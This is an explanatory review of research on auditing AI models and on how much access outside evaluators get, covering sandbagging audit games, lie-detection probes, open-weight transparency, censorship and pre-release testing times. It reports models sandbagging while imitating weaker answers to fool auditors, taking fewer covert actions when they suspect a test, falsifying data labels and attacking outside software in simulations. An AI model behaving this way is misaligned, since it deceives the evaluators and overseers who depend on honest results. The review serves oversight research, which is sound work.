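Neither of these experiments included an opponent who could study the auditor's methods and prepare against them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did. Sandbagging means hiding ability during a test, and it worries evaluators because developers often decide on safeguards after measuring what a model can do. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the study. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

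A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes to look for signs of deception, but it could not train the models. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three of the other models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. Random guessing with even odds would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

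Black-box methods failed mainly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their deliberate mistakes looked genuine. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the double negatives also triggered them in models that weren't sandbagging, so the blue team could not tell which readings to trust and couldn't safely act on them.

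In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked answers from a stronger model. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagger and exposed the one the team had missed. But some models that were not sandbagging also improved, and the final tally was still only two out of five.

That tally understates how useful fine-tuning is to an evaluator. Someone checking whether a model can help design a weapon needs to see its full performance, and doesn't have to determine whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove sandbagging. They also warn that it may work more easily on password-locked models than on models that underperform to serve their own goals. The exercise had one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier trial round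 in which black-box methods mostly worked, so it can't establish a detection rate. Because the red team trained the behaviour in directly, the exercise is closer to a case where a developer is dishonest than to one where sandbagging arises by accident during training.

### Access, data and computing power

An auditor who can't get more access may be able to get more of something else. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. Their auditor was a small neural network trained on examples with known answers, and they varied three things:

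- **Access** ran from the model's final answer, through the numerical scores behind it, to the activations of one or more hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor could use.
- **Compute** was the size of the auditing network, from about 500 adjustable numbers to 200,000.

For each combination they recorded the best score the auditor reached. Write P(a, n, c) for the score with access a, n queries and an auditing network of size c. Two combinations with equal scores are interchangeable for that audit. So if

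P(low access, 1,000 queries, c) = P(high access, 100 queries, c),

the extra access is worth 900 queries. This is what Goyal and colleagues mean by an exchange rate. When no number of queries makes the two sides equal, the auditor can't buy its way out of the missing access.

**Measuring unfairness.** The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups:

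gap = |average decision for group A − average decision for group B|

If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and let the auditor send each one between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries helped more because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having seen too few of them.

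**Detecting swapped answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's answer to a different case from the one the auditor submitted. The substitute was chosen to be similar but to get the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The auditor had to say which answers were genuine. Its score is the probability that it rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries it had or how large its network was. Seeing the model's numerical score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised the auditor's score by another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer (closest to the input) added a further 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more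 data hardly helped.

Access was therefore decisive here, though the experiment made the auditor's task easier in one respect. The cheating developer swapped the input and then handed over the true activations for the swapped case. A developer that controls the interface could try to falsify the activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that consistent fakes across many layers would be harder to produce than a false yes or no.

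**Detecting lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked the model whether a statement was true, and the model had an instruction, which the auditor couldn't see, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor had to identify the lies. On average, seeing one hidden layer improved its score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table gives average scores for one of the models, Mistral Small 3.1, with the largest auditing network.

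| Transcripts | Reply text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.614 | 0.691 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.948 |
| 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 |

For Mistral, an auditor with 1,000 transcripts and word probabilities scored 0.856, and one with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer scored 0.849, so ten times as much data roughly replaced the hidden layer. That ratio does not hold for other models. For Qwen 2.5 72B, an auditor scored 0.983 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer, but only 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Averaged over all four models, the score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. A regulator that based an access rule on tests of Mistral could therefore set the wrong rule for Qwen by a wide margin.

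A more serious problem with the lie-detection figures is that they drop on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With all the data and access available, the auditor averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model chose a wrong answer to a dangerous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. On those lies, the scores for two of the three models tested were close to chance, and more access made them worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which remain in the activations even though the auditor never sees the instruction itself. If so, some of the benefit of the hidden layer in the table comes from detecting an instruction that a real model that misleads its users is unlikely to have been given.

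Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. Their fairness results support this well. The case for trading off access against data is weaker when auditors are looking for deception, because it depends on their having labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie.

### Tests that the model recognises

Most of these experiments assume that the model will show the behaviour to an auditor who asks the right question, but it may not if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume such recognition is always present and affects every black-box result.

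Its main evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers counted covert actions, in which the model secretly broke a rule or hid something relevant from the people it worked for. In some runs, o3 wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed this reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning elsewhere, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two comparisons start from different rates, so the sizes of the changes shouldn't be compared directly, but in both, o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test.

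A black-box evaluator who ran the first set of tests would have measured 13.2% and could not have discovered that the rate nearly doubled without those few sentences. Sending more prompts of the same kind would only have made the misleading figure more precise. More test data can't replace internal access here, at least until somebody writes tests realistic enough that the model doesn't detect them.

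It is less clear from the experiment which access an evaluator needs. The researchers had to see the raw chain of thought, edit it and have the model continue from the edited version, none of which requires weights or activations. The argument for access to activations depends on models recognising a test without writing it down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo also notes that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. If they increased because the models no longer suspected a test, black-box results for these models were also too favourable. But changing activations can have other effects, and the tools that read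 them have the weaknesses described earlier, so the case for access to activations is less secure than the o3 result.

Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it would gain from the access it asks for. That is a reason to examine carefully how it gets from "black-box tests can mislead" to demands that include activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, though not a reason to doubt the o3 figures. The sandbagging games support the demand for fine-tuning quite strongly. No experiment has yet used a model that knows it is being tested to compare evaluators who have activations with evaluators who have only an editable chain of thought.

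### From planted behaviours to frontier models

Apart from the game that Marks and colleagues ran and the tests on o3 and Claude, the experiments used open-weight language models of 72 billion parameters or fewer, or much smaller classifiers. Their results are harder to apply to frontier models partly because of this difference in size, and partly because in nearly every case somebody had deliberately installed the behaviour or instructed the model to show it. How a behaviour arises affects how easily a tool can find it.

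In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the same quirk could be easy or hard to find with white-box tools, depending on how it had been planted. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models of about one billion parameters. The quirks included a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four white-box tools. Most researchers plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. When the quirk was instead worked into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise, it was often harder to find with the tools. It was generally harder still to find in models that had learned it from another model's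 output.

There is no simple way to correct for the training method, because the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) adds that the training can damage a model's general abilities and make its reasoning less natural, and that measures of this damage predict how well the tools recover the behaviour. A tool's success in an auditing game may therefore depend partly on side effects that a carefully trained commercial model wouldn't have.

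Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour that models had developed without anyone intending it, rather than behaviour planted for a test. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names had misled it. They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the model than when it had only the transcript.

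Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing reason why the same tools do well in games. A planted behaviour often involves something out of place, such as a secret word that is active in the model but absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt. The tools report both the cause and the mistake but rarely connect them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also revisited four published cases in which the autoencoder had suggested why Claude behaved as it did, including the Russian replies that led Anthropic to faulty training data. In all four, Opus could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

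This null result has two limits. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, which ruled out some of the most informative experiments. The test also covered only questions that anyone can answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. An auditor most needs internal access when no such check exists, for instance to decide whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. Failure on the checkable questions makes success on the others less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

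A frontier model could be harder to audit than the models in the games, because its faults may be spread more thinly through its training and it may be better at spotting tests. It could also be easier, because it may reason openly about what it is doing, which the sandbagging models had no need to do, and because auditors can now use much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5. The percentages in these experiments therefore can't be used to predict how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed.

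The evidence supports choosing access to fit the question. A regulator checking a lending model for discrimination mostly needs permission to send many queries. An evaluator who suspects hidden abilities needs to fine-tune the model, and one who suspects that it behaves well only when tested needs at least to read and edit its chain of thought. The case for access to activations is strongest when the outputs may be false, either because the developer has swapped them or because the model conceals what it is doing. Even then, the auditor needs time and a way to check the readings. The blue team's probes flagged a model that was sandbagging, but also flagged models that were not.

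## What outsiders learn when the weights are public

Most of the auditing games used open-weight models, because anyone may download them and the developer has little say in who studies them. These models are therefore a good test of whether having the weights lets people understand a model. Since 2025, outsiders have used them to establish facts that the developers had not disclosed, but often couldn't explain what they found.

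### What a download contains

A typical release consists of the weights, a description of the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and a licence. It usually leaves out the training data, the training code, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and any record of why the developer made its choices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, which covers two open-weight models from August 2025, gives the number of attention heads in each layer and the exact vocabulary size of 201,088 tokens. But it describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

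Without the training data, an outsider may see a fault but be unable to trace its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could trace the cause of Claude's Russian replies because Anthropic had the training data. Someone with only the weights might have found the same signs in the activations, but could not have checked where they came from.

A few projects publish their training materials as well as their weights. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the Allen Institute for AI's models along with about six trillion tokens of training text, the training code, the logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. Switzerland's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also comes with its datasets, and the chip maker AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from every major training stage. These models are small compared with some ordinary open-weight releases.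 The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

Only a fully open release lets an outsider establish that a model did not see a test's questions during training. The weights can sometimes prove that a text was in the training data, but a model may have seen a text it fails to recite. Some researchers found that rewarding a model for arbitrary answers raised its test scores as much as rewarding it for correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues point to leaked test questions as a possible cause, which outsiders can't rule out when the training data is secret. For Olmo 3, they could compare the questions used in the reward experiments with the earlier training text and remove any overlap.

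Checkpoints also let researchers study when a model learned something. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to find the order in which skills appeared, an order that the final weights alone don't record.

### Books stored in the weights

AI companies have argued in copyright cases that their models contain statistical patterns and no copies of particular works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this on 14 open-weight models and 200 books. They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

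p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, and repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book. They needed the model's probabilities for a text of their choosing, which many commercial services do not return.

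The table gives the percentage of each book covered by passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Both books are in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books on which all three models were trained.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
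| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words. To check for false alarms, they ran the test on books published after Llama's training ended. Only copyright notices and well-known quotations reached the threshold, and in one of these books every other passage fell short of it by a factor of more than a trillion.

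The finding that Llama 3.1 70B contained nearly all of *1984* is about as firm as findings from public weights get. But an average can mislead, since a developer could truthfully say that the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Most models had not memorised most of the books, so the result doesn't clearly favour either side in the lawsuits.

### Censorship in Chinese models

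Users reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, would not discuss some political subjects. The cause could have been the model itself or a filter on the company's servers. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found that the downloaded model also refused to discuss them when run on other people's machines, so at least part of the censorship was in the weights.

Naseh and colleagues drew sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had been removed from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the rest only if R1 censored them, which left about 10,030 prompts. For 97.3% of these, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and for the others it refused outright. Because the researchers kept only prompts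 that R1 censored, the total doesn't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) looked for the mechanism in the activations of nine open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. A linear probe separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones perfectly, but so did a probe for food and technology and one fitted to random labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of activations, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. A better test was to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. In the eight models tested this way, the probe was right 94% to 100% of the time at the best layer, so these models did represent political sensitivity as something general across topics.

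Frank then altered the activations in four models to see whether this representation affected the answers:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here v is the direction that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, scaled to length one, and h · v measures how far the activation h extends along it. Setting α to 1 removes the part of h that lies along v. Larger values, such as the 2 to 20 that Frank tried on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, make that part point in the opposite direction.

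Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but it substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event and 1% were accurate. Some of the errors may come from the strength of the intervention, although altering a different direction, associated with refusing harmful requests, never led the model to describe the wrong event. In the other three models together, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17. Frank concludes that without the censorship these models simply answer the question, but two more accurate answers are weak support for that. The evidence is stronger that the direction influences refusals, since altering unrelated directions had little effect on them.

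An audit that counts only refusals, or tests only in English, can also miss much of the censorship. Qwen3-8B refused four of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for following the Communist Party's line. The sample is small, and Frank found that such judges flag political slant more often than people do. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a separate audit in which 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request without refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

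### What stayed unexplained

The researchers in these studies could inspect every weight, yet Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons some texts are memorised are "not fully understood". *Harry Potter* probably appears in many more places online than *Sandman Slim*, which would help explain the difference in memorisation, but nobody outside Meta can count the copies in Llama's training data. For some other models, including Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, Cooper and colleagues had to infer from the memorised passages that the developers had trained on the books.

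Outsiders also can't tell from the weights who decided that R1 should avoid certain subjects, or how the developer carried out that decision. The stock answers suggest deliberate training, but a model could also learn official phrases from official text. DeepSeek's staff instructions and training examples would probably settle this.

More disclosure wouldn't fill every gap. Frank suggests that Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers because its knowledge of events is entangled with its representation of their sensitivity. That fits the result but doesn't explain why this model was entangled in that way and the other three were not. Outsiders already had the weights they needed to investigate this, but they lacked a good enough method for interpreting them.

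### From open models to closed ones

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones on benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. Models with similar scores may also work differently, since their developers may have used different data and training methods.

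The research on memorised books offers a direct test of transfer. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, chose mainly books that Llama had memorised and tried to recover them from four closed models. In the best run for each model, they recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 95.8%
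- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 76.8%
- Grok 3: 70.3%
- GPT-4.1: 4.0%

Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the list isn't a ranking. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

So the open models correctly suggested that closed ones might contain whole books, but were little help in predicting how much any particular model would reproduce. GPT-4.1's low figure is also hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. It may have memorised little of the book, or it may have had stronger safeguards. With the weights, Ahmed and colleagues could have calculated the probabilities directly instead of relying on the model to continue the text.

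Findings about internal representations transfer less well, even between open models. When Frank applied the political direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model of similar size, refusals went from five in 48 to four. Frank could reuse the method but had to find the direction again for each model, which requires access to that model's activations.

An open model from the same developer can sometimes give better clues about a closed model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models share most of their vocabulary with its closed models, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes their later training as similar to that of the closed o4-mini. The blog post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the open weights to pick out strange tokens and asked the closed GPT-5 about them. GPT-5 could translate several phrases from Chinese adult websites, which suggests that they were in its training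 data. A commenter objected that the tokens were selected by the size of the numbers that represent them, which several factors can influence. This objection weakens the method of selecting tokens more than the evidence from GPT-5's translations.

A developer may also give a closed model filters that don't appear in the weights of its open models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's closed Qwen3 Max, reached through a cloud service, returned error messages to sensitive prompts, probably because a filter on the server intercepted them. Someone who studied only the downloadable Qwen models would miss such a filter.

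### Current releases and the risk of misuse

Chinese companies have led open releases for most of 2026. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo, wrote in October that without two new American models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. One of the two was Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta gave it extra safety training and released it a few days after announcing a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Outsiders who study Meta's open weights are therefore not studying its best model. In a lecture that month, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models with permissive licences, while the main Claude and GPT models remain available only through their developers' services.

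The main argument against releasing weights is that the decision can't be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once. After it releases the weights, it can't see what people do with their copies. Someone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. If the company releases a corrected version, users may never install it. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken the safeguards by accident.

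Tse and colleagues reply that openness also lets many more people look for dangerous flaws, and lets defenders adapt the model and run it on their own machines. They add that the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, releases open-weight models, so it has an interest in this argument, though the framework recommends stricter thresholds for open releases than for closed ones.

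The need for computing power offers only temporary protection. Mozilla reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, and weights released today will still be available when running them is much cheaper. Outside scrutiny has benefits, as the work on books and censorship shows, but most of them come after the release. If outsiders then discover that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, they can warn people but can't recall the copies. Somebody therefore has to check the model for dangers of that kind while its developer still controls the weights.

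## Who gets access to closed models, and to how much

The developer of a closed model decides who may examine it before release, which parts they see and for how long. After release, anyone with an account can send it prompts. Researcher programmes, evaluation contracts and agreements with government institutes can provide more access, but these also generally require the developer's consent.

### Public accounts and vetted users

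Members of the public can query a closed model after signing up and accepting the terms of use, for as long as the developer offers it. They may have to wait for the newest model. In its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and customers of the API, the interface through which other companies' software queries the model, were to get access over the next few days.

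Users see the model's answers and sometimes a summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the API left out up to 80% of these summaries on long simulated hacking tasks.

People who test for dangerous abilities also risk losing some or all of their access, because their prompts look like an attacker's. OpenAI reviews accounts that, for example, repeatedly try to chain software exploits together, and may restrict, suspend or ban them. It may also move an account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses more requests. A researcher who didn't notice the change would underestimate what other users can get from the model. OpenAI acknowledges that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

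Security and biology specialists can apply to OpenAI for trusted access, which relaxes some of the restrictions. Under ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program showing that attackers could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. An ordinary subscriber who tried to measure this ability would therefore find almost none of it. Vetted defenders can see far more, but OpenAI chooses and monitors them, and it set up the programme to help people defend their own systems.

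### Research credits and a safe harbour

Some developers also give academics free API credits. The developer chooses which applicants receive them, and the credits pay for more queries but don't necessarily show more of the model. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), objected that such programmes reach too narrow a range of researchers, have too little funding and are not independent of the companies' interests.

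Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research (a legal safe harbour) and not to close their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The second promise matters because a researcher who loses their account halfway through a study can't finish it, even if nobody sues.

Later proposals attach more conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and want the protection drafted so that it doesn't leave a gap in liability. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) suggests contracts that waive liability for good-faith research but require evaluators to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. These conditions seem reasonable, but if the developer decides what counts as good faith, the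 protection will be weakest for researchers who are about to publish something that embarrasses the developer.

### Contracted evaluators and government institutes

OpenAI describes pre-release testing by contracted evaluators as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to early checkpoints. OpenAI still chooses the teams and supplies the checkpoints.

Outside testers received different kinds of access to Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, got versions with safeguards and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Apollo Research got a near-final version with a visible chain of thought. Four private red-teaming organisations, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, got grey-box access through a special API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

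OpenAI's own red team had access to more information than the four outside organisations, including the chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. It found new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that made Astra help develop exploits. The outside organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. This was not a controlled comparison, since the teams differed in effort and OpenAI was fixing weaknesses during the testing. But OpenAI writes that the extra information made weaknesses easier to discover.

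Government institutes also get access mostly by agreement. According to Hurel and colleagues, UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security. Both institutes have had unusually detailed access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes design details, lists of known vulnerabilities and several versions of their safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and replies.

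### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels so that evaluators and developers can state plainly what access evaluators had. Each level includes everything in the one before. In the table, a system prompt is the instructions the developer places before the user's message, and a scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

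| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and replies, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, classifier responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the classifiers themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the contents and how the developer selected them |
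| Product | System prompt, list of tools | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the scaffold |
| Developer's tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

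AL1 is usually called black-box access, but it requires more than that name suggests. It still leaves out much of what worked in the auditing experiments. The fine-tuning that restored sandbagging models to full performance requires AL2, and most of the tools that read activations require AL3. AL1 lets evaluators read the chain of thought but doesn't mention editing it, which the researchers had to do to show that o3 behaved better when it suspected a test.

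Token probabilities, which come with AL2, can save an evaluator a lot of sampling. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the interface returns token probabilities for a reply the evaluator supplies, they can multiply them to get the one-in-a-thousand figure directly. However, they must already have that reply in mind, and if the model reasons before it answers, the figure applies to only one chain of thought.

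Developers have at times provided several parts of AL2, including fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues conclude that all of AL2 is "clearly within reach". That is plausible, but providing each part to someone once is easier than providing all of them to every evaluator. They found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

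Evaluators also have to take some of what they receive on trust. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The statement was useful, but METR could not check it without seeing those results. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, based partly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level.

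In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available information and products. Access to the chain of thought has since improved somewhat. Apollo Research and UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning before the model's release in September. OpenAI's account of their work doesn't mention access to activations or training data, so access to those seems much the same as in January.

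### How long evaluators get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also considers twenty business days the minimum appropriate for most of these evaluations. Reported testing times are usually much shorter. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* from developers' and evaluators' reports, using research by Claude Opus 4.6 and some manual checks. The table gives a selection and adds OpenAI's figure for Astra.

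| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
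| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These figures don't establish a steady decline, because the evaluators ran different tests, some of which take longer than others, and many developers never disclose the time they allowed. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 gave it only about 15 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

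Apollo Research decided that it could not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. It did report on Astra, though with limited time and access. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 41.1% of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because evaluation awareness was so high and testing time so short.

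A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been more useful, but Apollo had no access to that model's chain of thought, so it could not compare how often the two models voiced a suspicion of being tested. Access to the older model's reasoning might have fixed this, but a third day with the newer model's chain of thought would not have.

An evaluation lasting a few days may find dangerous behavior, but it can rarely rule it out. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, for example by contributing malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in two of 500. However, UK AISI did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent.

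Longer tests require the developer to assign staff to support them and may delay a release. The model may also change during testing, so that evaluators spend a month on a version that differs from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access could partly make up for a short test, since token probabilities give more precise results from fewer samples. But they warn that extra information helps little if evaluators have no time to use it.

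### Models kept for internal use

Developers use their models internally before release, when most outsiders cannot prompt them. OpenAI's staff used versions of Astra as coding agents before the launch. The company encrypted the checkpoints, monitored every run in which the model used tools and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It had tightened its controls after earlier OpenAI models seriously misbehaved while attempting difficult hacking problems, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models can therefore cause trouble outside the company before customers have access to them.

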